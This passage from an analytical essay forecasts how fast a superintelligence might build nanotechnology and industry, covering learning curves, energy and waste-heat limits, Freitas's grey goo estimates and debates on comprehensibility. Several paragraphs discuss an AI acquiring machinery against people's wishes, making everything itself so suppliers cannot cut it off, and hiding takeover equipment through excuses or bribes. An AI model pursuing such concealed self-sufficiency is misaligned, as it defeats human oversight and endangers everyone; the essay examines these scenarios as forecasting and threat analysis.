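Both routes consist of stages that have to happen in order, and each stage takes rounds of experiments. In an invented example, if the intermediate route has 12 stages, each needing five two-week rounds, the experiments last 120 weeks. If the direct route has four stages, each needing 40 one-week rounds, they last 160 weeks. A forecaster who doesn't know which route the system will take could still say that the work will last between 2.3 and 3.1 years, so not knowing the route adds only about nine months of uncertainty.

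The number of rounds matters far more. With ten times as many, the same routes take 23 and 31 years. Faster thinking doesn't make a sample settle or a protein fold any sooner. It can reduce the number of rounds through better simulation and choice of experiments, and a rich system can run many experiments at once, but it can't start a stage that needs a tool before the tool exists. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that the problem is mostly cognitive and that testing doesn't have to take very long. They say their book's argument doesn't depend on this, and its takeover scenario leaves out general-purpose atomic manufacturing. Moriarty's ten months with a diamond surface suggest that testing could be slow, though a patient system with a thousand needles would have made more progress in a year than his group did.

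People have a poor record of forecasting when nanotechnology will arrive. In 1995, Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would come no later than 2010. By 2015, Drexler no longer expected nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might manage it, and his pessimism proved correct. These were all forecasts of human research, so they are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do, but they show how easily people who understand a design underestimate the work of making it.

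Forecasters cannot predict the exact designs of the machines today, but they can predict part of the order in which the technologies will appear. On the intermediate route, floppy machines have to come before stiff ones, and on either route, single working devices have to come before factories full of them. These stages also leave traces, such as orders for instruments and chemicals, laboratory space, and electricity use, so an observer might be able to tell roughly how far the work has progressed.

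Bostrom also considered the order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology might arrive, claiming in 1998 that each would lead to the other fairly soon. He expected nanotechnology to make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain, and guessed that researchers would then find the software within a few years, either by using neural networks or evolution-like methods or by copying human brains into computers. In his interview, Drexler estimates that atomically precise manufacturing could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of roughly a million, which suggests why the hardware would help so much.

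Neural networks became powerful on ordinary chips, without assemblers, so the half of Bostrom's claim that matters now is that superintelligence would lead to nanotechnology. That half is less secure, because it requires assemblers to be feasible and all those rounds of experiment to fit within "fairly soon." Bostrom also considered superintelligence without nanotechnology. He thought that much could still change in a very short time, but that the most radical possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, would probably not happen.

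Until the first assembler works, the system depends on known machinery, so Binder's calculation still applies. Doubling every 14 months, the system would be four to six times its original size by the end of the invented schedules above. Forecasting the growth rate once the assembler works would require the speeds and error rates that the National Research Council's committee didn't think anyone could predict. It is hard to rule out a doubling time of either an hour or a year from the design studies alone.

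The route to nanotechnology has very little effect on the end state or the outer limits of growth. The amount of sunlight reaching the Earth and the system's goals for using it are the same whether the system got its first assembler from a needle or from a protein.

### Building a whole production base alone

How quickly a first assembler would change the world also depends on whether its owner could manage without other people's help. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008, over an essay Hanson had written in 1999.

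In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) claims that futurists are biased toward expecting future technologies and communities to be far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. He thinks people imagine self-sufficiency easily because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and because a cell makes most of what it needs. But people became rich through a worldwide division of labour. His examples of the bias include what he calls genie nanotech (a refrigerator-sized box that turns a few chemicals into any product), early space colonies, and a small group whose sudden advances let it take over everything.

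Hanson also notes that manufacturing was about 15% of American output at the time, and the equipment for it about 5%. Control over atoms directly promises only to make that equipment cheap. To get the rest, a single device would have to do everything that factory workers, inspectors and repairers do, which he thought would take AI far beyond what existed. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, lists atomic precision, general-purpose factories and self-reproduction as separate assumptions with separate consequences. If a local plant could copy itself within a year, the first power to achieve this might gain a large and sudden advantage. In his view, the size of the advantage depends on what production cost just before, and its suddenness on how long a copy takes.

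Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, argues that a group with nanotechnology could supply itself in a way that software developers can't. Anyone who builds better software still has to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and can't improve either. A group that can build with atoms could use the ones around it as identical, flawless parts and get power from its own solar cells. It could then reinvest all its gains in itself and grow at its own rate. He imagines sending a modern computer back to 1950, and thinks that whoever received it couldn't take over the world with it, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. Someone who received a nanofactory and a library of designs might manage it, because the nanofactory contains its own supply chain.

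He didn't think this would happen overnight. Self-replication comes in degrees, and a machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive chip it can't make. If many countries are racing and sharing some of their results, no country will suddenly be the only one with the technology. He also suspected that *Nanosystems* was careful about everything except debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken part fails at once, visibly, and without side effects. Programmers have complete control over every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want.

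Measuring self-replication by degree can hide a jump, however. If a set of machines makes a fraction f of its own weight and its owner buys the rest, each tonne of purchases supports 1/(1 − f) tonnes of machines, which is 1.3 tonnes at 25%, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. In the long run the machines can't multiply faster than the supply of the parts they can't make grows, so even a system at 99% is limited by the growth of, for example, chip production. At 100% that limit disappears, so the last step changes the forecast more than all the earlier ones, though it may be technically small.

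Hanson replied in 2008 that nothing guarantees local production. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, one of his posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he recalls that experts in the 1970s expected everyone to share a few huge computers, and that the personal computer proved them wrong. He thinks people generalized too far from that case. In bulk processing, for example, a plant's output rises with its volume, while its cost rises with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the volume costs about four times as much, or half as much per tonne. But small plants nearby save on transport and can offer more variety. Hanson thinks nobody can tell from one or two of these factors where production will settle.

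Yudkowsky answered that computers are general-purpose machines that hardly ever send a hard task to a distant specialised processor, even though sending information costs almost nothing. This example is out of date, because people who ask a chatbot a question in 2026 are sending a task to specialised chips in somebody else's data centre. Hanson had already remarked in 2008 that computing was becoming less local, and he has the stronger argument about how a market economy would arrange things.

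But a system that had acquired machinery against people's wishes would have another reason to make everything itself, because its suppliers could cut it off. Hanson grants that self-sufficiency is physically possible and doubts only that people would choose it, since a small group that trades can do far more than one that doesn't. A system in conflict with its suppliers could accept being less capable, especially if it needed them only until it could make every part itself. His objection about automation doesn't apply either, because a superintelligence would itself be the missing AI. Yudkowsky recognized the importance of AI here as early as 1999, when he wrote in his first reply to the essay that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, unless AI had reached semi-automated design by the time of the assembler breakthrough.

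Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone would notice an AI building the equipment for a takeover. Hanson observed that the less local manufacturing is, the harder this would be to hide. Yudkowsky thought that a system only partway beyond human social skills could find good excuses or pay bribes, and might need little more than some proteins ordered by post, since ribosomes are already general factories. Hanson thought this credited an extreme amount of intelligence to a machine that was a week old and had had no other noticeable effect on the world. How local production is also matters for forecasting. If production still depends on many suppliers, their order books and the growth of their industries limit the system's growth, and outsiders can measure both. If one site can make everything, the system may double many times before anyone gets a good measurement of its doubling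 time.

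## Forecasting growth when the machines keep improving

In the third phase the machines improve while they multiply, so one fixed doubling time can't describe their growth. A forecast requires the initial doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks. Estimates for known machinery put the initial doubling time at about a year. Engineers began collecting evidence on the rate of shrinkage in the 1930s, though they weren't studying self-improving machines.

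### Learning curves

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products follow the same pattern with different percentages. If the first unit costs C, the Qth costs about C × Q⁻ᵇ, where b measures how steeply the cost falls. The cost then halves after every 1/b doublings of total production, which is about three doublings for Wright's 20%.

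In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar collected such figures from several sectors. The last column below converts each one into a fall in cost per doubling.

| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Computer hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
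| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |

The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its raw data, so Davidson and Hadshar rely mostly on the other rows. They reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can produce twice as many a month, which doubles the growth rate. They estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

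Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is far outside that range. At 0.2, a single doubling makes the product 32 times cheaper. Part of the gap arises because the study behind this figure measured accumulated research spending, not units made. The hardware row counts units, and its chips look much like other electronic goods. Davidson and Hadshar think it roughly reasonable to use research spending for robots, since twice as many robots would allow twice as many experiments, but they treat Moore's law as an outlier.

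Falling costs are weaker evidence of faster growth than they seem. Wright measured labour, and an economy whose workers are cheap robots gains little by saving labour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate from American tables going back to 1947, assuming free labour throughout, and finds that it has more than halved since then. Goods became much cheaper over those decades, but largely because manufacturers replaced workers with more and better machines. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would suit an automated economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. So past learning curves probably overstate how much faster the machines could have copied themselves. Engineers in an automated economy would try to save machinery instead, and might learn to do that quickly, but there is no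 long record of anyone trying.

Binder also estimates how fast an automated economy could grow by using the best existing or historical methods, without inventing anything. It could drop what only human workers need, run every plant nearly as well as the best ones, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The economy could make this gain only once, and the estimate suggests that a one-year doubling time is a cautious starting point.

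### Ten doublings

Suppose the stock first doubles in one year and its growth rate doubles after every n doublings. With n = 3, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the tenth takes six and a half weeks. The ten doublings take 5.4 years in total and multiply the stock by 1,024.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (n) | Time for a thousandfold increase | Length of the eleventh doubling | Time for infinitely many doublings |
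|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6.5 weeks | 6 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 3 months | 10 years |

Machines that never improved would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. A starting doubling time of six months would halve every figure in the table. If the growth rate rose smoothly instead of in steps, the thousandfold increase would take 1.4, 3.9 or 5.4 years. These differences are large for anyone preparing for the growth, but all the estimates are on the scale of years, and they rest on an assumption about learning that includes no details of the machines' design.

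The last column can't be right. Each stage of n doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the stages add up to 2n years, like the halving delays in the toy calculation for Good's machines. With n = 3, the stock of machines would become infinite after six years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* finds the same flaw in simple models of intelligence explosions, in which progress goes to infinity. An infinite result at a finite date means the model leaves something out, but a forecaster who can say what is missing can still use the earlier part of the curve.

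### How fast a copy could be, and how many would fit

Speed is one thing the model leaves out. Davidson and Hadshar look for the fastest plausible doubling time among living things. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy's machines. So Davidson and Hadshar turn to animals with brains, which can adjust their behaviour to what they sense. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week at 29°C, and a female lays up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population can double roughly every day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks to double.

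This proves that complicated things can copy themselves in days. It is weak evidence for a ceiling on speed, because evolution had no particular reason to find the fastest possible design, and flies can't take instructions. The ceiling barely affects the time for a thousandfold increase, though. With n = 1, a minimum doubling time of one day adds only a few hours to the two years. Even a minimum equal to the rats' doubling time lengthens the total to only about 2.6 years, since the first few doublings take most of the time.

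Energy matters more. Robert Freitas gives the sunlight reaching the Earth as about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so a civilisation that captured all the sunlight could use nearly 9,000 times as much. Davidson and Hadshar put the room for expansion at three to four orders of magnitude, or 10 to 13 doublings.

Suppose the starting stock of machines uses about as much energy as the whole world does today. With n = 5, the stock reaches the energy limit after 7.5 to 8.3 years, and its last doublings still take three months each. The machines never double nearly as fast as flies or rats, because they reach the limit before they have improved enough. With n = 3, they come close to the rats' rate. Growth gets fast enough for the biological comparison to matter only with n = 1.

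Davidson and Hadshar's own calculation gives much faster growth, with doubling times of a few days for n = 5 and a few hours for n = 3. They start with the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that companies had made by 2025 and estimate that 5% of the sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ human-sized robots at 100 watts each, which leaves room for 30 doublings. But 100,000 such robots draw only 10 megawatts, about as much as a few wind turbines produce. An economy that also has to copy its mines and power stations starts much closer to the limit.

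The size of the starting stock affects learning too. A system that controls a thousandth of the world's steelworks and doubles them adds very little to the world's experience of making steel, so its costs should hardly fall. It would have to double them about ten times before its own experience mattered much. For a new kind of robot, or a machine nobody has built before, nearly all the experience is the system's own, so learning starts at once. Learning should therefore be fast in new machinery and slow in everything the new machinery depends on.

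### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, however advanced they are. This waste heat causes negligible warming today compared with carbon emissions. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi, 2024) shows that if energy use kept growing by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. Energy use would double only about 14 times in that period.

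The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space. For a simplified Earth, the power it radiates is

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant of nature and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Putting in the numbers shows that a planet 4°C warmer could shed about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now. That is about 500 times the world's present energy use, or nine doublings. Machines that run on sunlight add much less heat, because most of that light would have warmed the ground anyway, but the supply of sunlight limits them instead.

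Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, used this formula to work out how quickly molecular machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves, which is the grey goo story. He went through the scenario in stages:

1. The smallest self-copying assembler he could imagine has about 70 million atoms. With arms that place a million atoms or molecules a second, it could copy itself in about 100 seconds.
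2. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.
3. Building a kilogram of product in this way would release about 100 megajoules of heat. The world contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so the whole job would release 5 × 10²³ joules.
4. At 10¹⁶ watts, the Earth would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds to shed that much heat, so the job would take about 20 months.

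Heat prolongs the growth and also changes it from exponential to linear. Once the machines release as much heat as the planet can shed, their total output stops rising, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines tolerate a global average temperature of 27°C. They reach 50 million tonnes in about the first two hours, then need seven months for the remaining 17 doublings.

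The 20-month figure depends on two choices. One is the limit on warming, which Freitas set at 4°C because that was about the least warming people would notice at once. Yudkowsky points out that this limit restrains the machines only if somebody is watching for unexplained heat. If nobody is, Freitas's table allows much faster growth, but heat still limits it. Living matter boils above 100°C, and staying below that temperature would stretch the last doubling to about 12 days.

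The other choice is the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler has argued that almost reversible chemistry might reduce it to 0.1, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could reach that figure, and green plants, after a few billion years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. So one property of the machines' chemistry could change the time they take to overrun the planet by a factor of a thousand. Nobody can measure that property before the machines exist, but anyone who knew it could estimate the time without knowing anything else about the design.

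### Delays and stubborn parts

Heat and energy only limit the far end of the curve. Construction delays bend it much earlier. Binder gives a simple version, in which machines that would grow at rate k if they started work immediately take a time L to build and install. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL)

With k = 1 per year and a delay of six months, the stock doubles in about a year. If learning makes the machines a thousand times cheaper, k rises to 1,024 and the doubling time falls to 27 days, compared with a few hours if there were no delay. A thousandfold increase in the stock takes 3.1, 6.3 or 8.0 years for n = 1, 3 or 5, instead of the 2.0, 5.4 or 7.5 years it would take without the delay.

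With the delay, the stock also never becomes infinite at any date, because the successive stages no longer halve in length as the machines get cheaper. In the long run they shrink like ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕, and the sum of that series grows without end. Engineers would learn to shorten the delays too, but some have a minimum length. Binder mentions concrete that has to set, furnace linings that have to cure, and advanced chips, which now spend about 90 days in production.

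Another omission is that some things may hardly improve at all. Davidson and Hadshar concede that their robot calculation leaves out other kinds of equipment, and that one kind with a poor learning curve and no substitute could hold back the rest. Suppose 10% of the machine time needed to copy the economy goes into something that never gets easier. Even if everything else took no machine time, the growth rate could rise only tenfold, and a one-year doubling time could never fall below five weeks. Jones and Tonetti found something similar in their model of American growth. When they froze the set of automated tasks, productivity growth fell dramatically, even though the machines kept improving rapidly at the tasks they already did.

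A superintelligence would look for substitutes, which is a good reason to doubt that any part would remain a bottleneck for decades. But the whole thousandfold increase takes less than a decade, so even a five-year bottleneck would change the forecast a lot.

### When the engineers change

All of this extrapolates from industries that people ran. Yudkowsky thinks such extrapolations fail once something smarter does the work, and he borrows his argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship they called the Phillips curve. In the 1970s the American central bank stopped restraining inflation, hoping for lower unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, the curve shifted, and the country got high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters should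 rely not on such regularities but on the underlying facts about people and technology that stay the same when policy changes.

Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. In 2001 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power growing at the same pace even after a cheap computer would match a billion human brains. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because the pace of chip improvement depended on how quickly human engineers could solve problems of a given difficulty, so faster engineers should speed up Moore's law.

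He illustrates the point with a calculation he doesn't take literally. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers themselves run on computers, the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This is the case n = 1 with a starting time of 18 months. He also notes that physics seems to allow minds that run a million times faster than ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd if such minds still needed 18 months for each new generation of chips.

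The argument is a stronger objection to Moore's law than to Wright's. Moore's law forecasts progress from the passage of time, while Wright's forecasts it from the number of machines built, so it already allows for a system that learns faster because it builds faster. But Wright's law also assumes that the builder learns a certain amount from each machine, and every builder so far has been human. Binder's evidence from old steel mills is another reason for caution, because engineers there spent seventy years saving labour when wages were high, and automation would change wages. Popper also wanted a trend to be explained before anyone relied on it.

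Yudkowsky's example of a better forecast comes from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the reaction had reached the same multiplication without waiting for the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who kept adding uranium and extrapolating from earlier measurements could have reached this faster growth without warning. Fermi knew where it would begin because he understood the nuclear physics.

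Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. He admits that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions, all of which pointed to faster growth than the measured curves suggest. This is a serious objection to treating n = 3 as a constant of nature, but it isn't an argument for strong unpredictability. Yudkowsky warns that people who declare the subject unknowable may be predicting less well than they could.

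Hanson prefers measured regularities, and in 2008 he defended them with a longer history. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that the next one would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. On the learning curve with n = 3, machines reach that speed only after twelve doublings. Hanson warned that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms for situations nobody has seen, and that people should test their ideas on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky replied that everybody who argues from history picks a different history. Kurzweil picked Moore's law, and someone in an online discussion picked predictions of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, and it also applies to learning curves, because the forecast depends on whether robots turn out to be more like chips or chemicals.

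### A jump or a steeper curve

Defenders of the learning curve can accept that a superintelligence learns more from each machine than people would, and still keep the curve. If it learns ten times as much, it learns from a thousand machines what people would learn from ten thousand, which puts it 3.3 doublings ahead. But it still needs n further doublings for each halving of the cost, so the extra intelligence gives a one-time gain. With n = 3, every later doubling takes less than half as long as it otherwise would, and the thousandfold increase takes 2.5 years instead of 5.4. With n = 5, it takes 4.7 years instead of 7.5.

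Davidson and Hadshar's starting figure of one year already includes some of that gain, because it allows for AI managers who get two to four times as much out of a factory. Adding the full gain would count that part twice and make the forecast too fast.

The reply works if the advantage stays at about ten, but it may not. Builders with no theory of forces might lose a thousand rope bridges before one held, while an engineer with good measurements can build one that holds on the first try. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of us as the engineer is of those builders, it might learn 10,000 times as much as we do from each attempt. Even as a one-time gain, that would cut a one-year doubling time to 17 days for n = 3, or eight weeks for n = 5. The advantage could also grow as the machines became more complicated, which would change the slope itself, and the historical values of n would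 no longer be a guide.

It is hard to say which is more likely. The scientific method was this kind of jump for humans, and it came from learning how to learn, so a system that improves its own thinking might make several in a row. But progress along a learning curve depends partly on facts that nobody can work out by thinking alone, such as how long a bearing lasts at a certain load. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, so the change from human to AI learners would come early, while doublings still took about a year and most of the growth lay ahead.

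### Whether the improvements get harder

Hanson had raised a different objection in 1998, that engineers make the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. People who believe in an explosion, he wrote, often picture an engineer making itself 1% smarter and assume that this task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling adds less. Average IQ scores rose a lot during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades computers made chip designers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips also became harder to design. Hanson thought that a gain in intelligence would make some kinds of work cheaper and so give world output a one-time jump, without making it grow faster afterwards.

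A learning curve already allows for improvements getting harder. With n = 3, each halving of the cost takes eight times as much total production as the last one. Hanson mentioned factory workers, whose productivity follows a power law of the same kind. Growth still accelerates in the worked example because the machines that do the learning multiply along with everything else. Human researchers never multiplied nearly that fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses the evidence on diminishing returns to estimate when such loops accelerate, and concludes that a loop that includes chip production as well as chip design would very likely accelerate eventually.

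Hanson's objection would still succeed if the difficulty rose faster than a learning curve allows, so that costs stopped falling. In the extreme case, the machines never improve and the thousandfold increase takes ten years. This is a real possibility for some kinds of machinery, but it only sets the slow end of the forecast and is no reason to think forecasting is impossible. Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence if chip design became much harder just when AIs took over, and he seems right.

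### The range and the ignorance

Estimates of the time needed for a thousandfold increase range widely, from two to ten years. The two-year estimate uses the steepest ordinary learning curve and ignores delays, while the ten-year estimate assumes no learning at all. Better data on how robots and factories improve would narrow the range. Earth has room for about nine to thirteen doublings, and discoveries about machines are unlikely to change that range much.

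We can only guess how a superintelligence would change the slope of the historical curves, because nobody has watched a learner much better than people progress along one. It might bring a one-time gain of tenfold or ten-thousandfold, or an advantage that keeps growing. The heat that a molecular assembler would release is almost as uncertain, so the ends of any forecast range for these quantities are mostly arbitrary. But nearly everything a better learner might do would make growth faster than the historical curves. Delays, parts that are hard to improve, and physics limit how much faster.

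Some of the uncertainty would disappear once the growth began. With n = 1, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, so forecasters could learn a lot from two good measurements. With n = 5, the first five years would look like steady growth, and a forecast that extended that trend would be badly wrong about the sixth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth in the ordinary economy. In July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of such growth, so there was no first doubling to measure yet.

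## Whether the system's capacity would be beyond human comprehension

Growth forecasts use quantities such as doubling times and power supplies, which people can measure without understanding the machines. Every forecast could therefore come true while the machines stayed beyond human comprehension, just as bakers could forecast how their dough would rise without knowing what yeast was.

### What there is to comprehend

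Bats show that people can comprehend a capacity in some ways but not in others. Zoologists can measure how well a bat finds its way in the dark by stringing thinner and thinner wires across a room until it starts to hit them. They can also explain that the bat avoids the wires by calling and timing the echoes. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns after about a hundredth of a second. Anyone with a night-vision camera can check whether the bat caught the moth. But nobody can imagine what it is like to perceive a room through echoes, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in his 1974 article "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"

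Nobody could imagine what it is like to be a superintelligence. Vinge described one possibility for a science fiction convention in 1996. Billions of linked minds would combine into larger ones to work on a very hard problem, then split into smaller ones, some perhaps no bigger than a human's, when the work needed mobility. He thought this would undermine the idea of a lasting self. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that people might know posthumans had filled the universe with pleasure and still have no idea what that pleasure felt like. In that respect, we might understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand us, but he thought ordinary humans might still usefully predict much of what posthumans did.

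People can't know what it is like to be a superintelligence, but they can't know what it is like to be a bat either, and zoologists can still study bats. That is no reason to expect a superintelligence's motors or proofs to be mysterious. The claims that matter for machinery are that people couldn't explain how it works or couldn't check what it does.

### The goldfish

Vinge argues that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above goldfish, so we couldn't understand it however well it explained itself, just as a goldfish couldn't be taught to understand people.

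Hanson objected in 1998 that this treats intelligence as a single ranking, in which no creature can understand one ranked much higher. He thought goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. A mind with general language can express a huge range of claims, so it can follow an explanation of almost anything if the explanation is detailed enough. He thought even some very stupid computer programs could do this. People would then share with a superintelligence the capacity for abstract thought that goldfish seem to lack.

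There may be a level of ability above ours that we can't recognize, just as a goldfish doesn't know that it lacks language. The theory of computation offers some reassurance. Since the 1930s mathematicians have proposed many models of a general-purpose computer, and every realistic one can compute exactly the same things, given enough time and memory. A simple calculator can't do everything a phone can, but with enough time and storage a phone could do everything a supercomputer can. Nobody has found a further step like the one from calculator to phone. It would be odd if minds had such a step when computers don't, though computing something may not be the same as understanding it.

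Finney questioned the insect side of the analogy. His insects are quite good at avoiding people but probably don't "understand" anything, so they have no understanding that could fail when they meet a human. He therefore replaced understanding with something insects do have, a built-in model of the world that is good enough to act on. On that reading, we might get by with a few crude rules about superintelligences, which is a bleak prospect but less hopeless than the goldfish's.

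Arbital calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable if it can win by options that we couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even if we glimpsed them beforehand. This sounds like the goldfish's position. The entry's example, much like MIRI's, is an air conditioner design shown to people who lived centuries ago. Unlike a goldfish, though, those people could learn the relevant facts about gases from a visiting engineer in a few days.

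Vinge himself softened his view of the superhuman mind in 1998, when he suggested that it might resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It would collect and compare vast amounts of information outside its top-level consciousness, and the part that made the decisions might not seem much deeper than a person. He pointed out that self-awareness is probably also a very small part of what goes on in a human mind.

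If he is right, talking to a superintelligence might be like talking to an experienced doctor who can tell at a glance that a patient is seriously ill but can't explain how they know. People could understand its goals, its conclusions and much of its conversation, but neither they nor the part of it that was talking would know where its judgments came from. This is a much narrower kind of incomprehensibility than the goldfish's, and it already exists between people.

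### McGinn and Deutsch

The philosopher Colin McGinn has a more careful version of the goldfish argument. In a 1989 article, "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?", he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that we can grasp, so we are probably closed to something too. Noam Chomsky gives a similar example of a rat in a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers. The rat could run the maze all its life without learning the rule, because it cannot form the concept of a prime.

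McGinn thought that the link between brain and consciousness is closed to us in this way. Introspection shows us our experiences but not our brains, and looking at a brain shows us cells and chemicals but not experiences, so neither could give us the concept that connects them. He didn't think the connection was magical, and thought a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

David Deutsch holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If an alien understood something that we don't because it had more speed or memory, he argues, we could make up the difference with time, paper and computers. If the difference came from anything else, no series of steps that we could follow would lead to the explanation. Deutsch thinks that believing in such explanations amounts to believing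 that the world isn't explicable, much like believing in the supernatural.

The first half of the dilemma seems to skip a step. With enough time and paper, people could carry out any calculation, but they wouldn't necessarily understand it. Somebody who worked through one second of Deep Blue's program by hand would have a move after six years but no idea why it was good. John Searle made this point in 1980 with his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Deutsch's argument also needs the premise that understanding is itself a kind of program, which people could run too. That may well be true, but if a roomful of people with pencils ran a superintelligence's program for understanding something, it isn't clear that any of them would have that understanding.

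McGinn's argument depends on something peculiar to consciousness, because we know experiences only from the inside and brains only from the outside. Motors and molecular machines have parts in space that instruments can follow, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to be beyond human understanding. Daniel Dennett also objected to McGinn's comparison of humans to monkeys, arguing that a monkey can't understand the question of free will and so isn't baffled by it, whereas people can ask the questions that McGinn thinks they can't answer.

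Quantum mechanics is probably the best support in the physical sciences for McGinn's view. Its prediction of the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion, but after a century physicists still argue about how to interpret the theory. Engineers have nevertheless used it to build lasers and transistors. If some of a superintelligence's physics were beyond our understanding in the same way, we could probably still learn to calculate with it.

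### Explanations that are too long

Deutsch treats limits of time and memory as practical details, but a person trying to understand a machine has limited time. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, and that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

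People understand the question this proof answers, how the program divided it into cases, and why the check settles it, but not the proof's details. There may be no shorter reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number. If so, there is nothing deeper to comprehend, and a superintelligence would be in the same position as we are, except that it could read the proof faster.

Other explanations might be long without being just lists of cases. A person who reads for 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, at 250 words a minute, gets through 1.2 billion words. No single person could read a longer explanation, even if every sentence in it were easy. Memory is a tighter limit. Psychologists find that people can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once, so they have to divide a complicated thing into parts and consider a few at a time. Proteins are hard to understand partly because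 they are hard to divide this way. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts most protein shapes well, and chemists know the forces involved, but thousands of atoms act on one another at the same time, so there is often no short explanation of why a given chain folds as it does.

Groups can get round some of these limits. In the 1998 discussion in Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that companies are superintelligences and that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity has already happened. Hanson agreed that groups understand things no single person does, and thought that individual limits on complexity needn't apply to humanity as a whole.

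Groups of people can understand a 747 because its engineers divided it into parts. Someone knew why each part had its shape, and the parts connected in ways simple enough for other engineers to work with. A machine designed by a superintelligence wouldn't have to divide so neatly. Animals didn't evolve that way, and neither did the oscillator produced by a genetic algorithm that turned out to be a radio. But the experimenters did work out what that circuit was doing. A superintelligence would also have reason to use separate parts, because they are easier to test and repair. So it seems likely that groups of people could understand many of its machines but would find some very hard.

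### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

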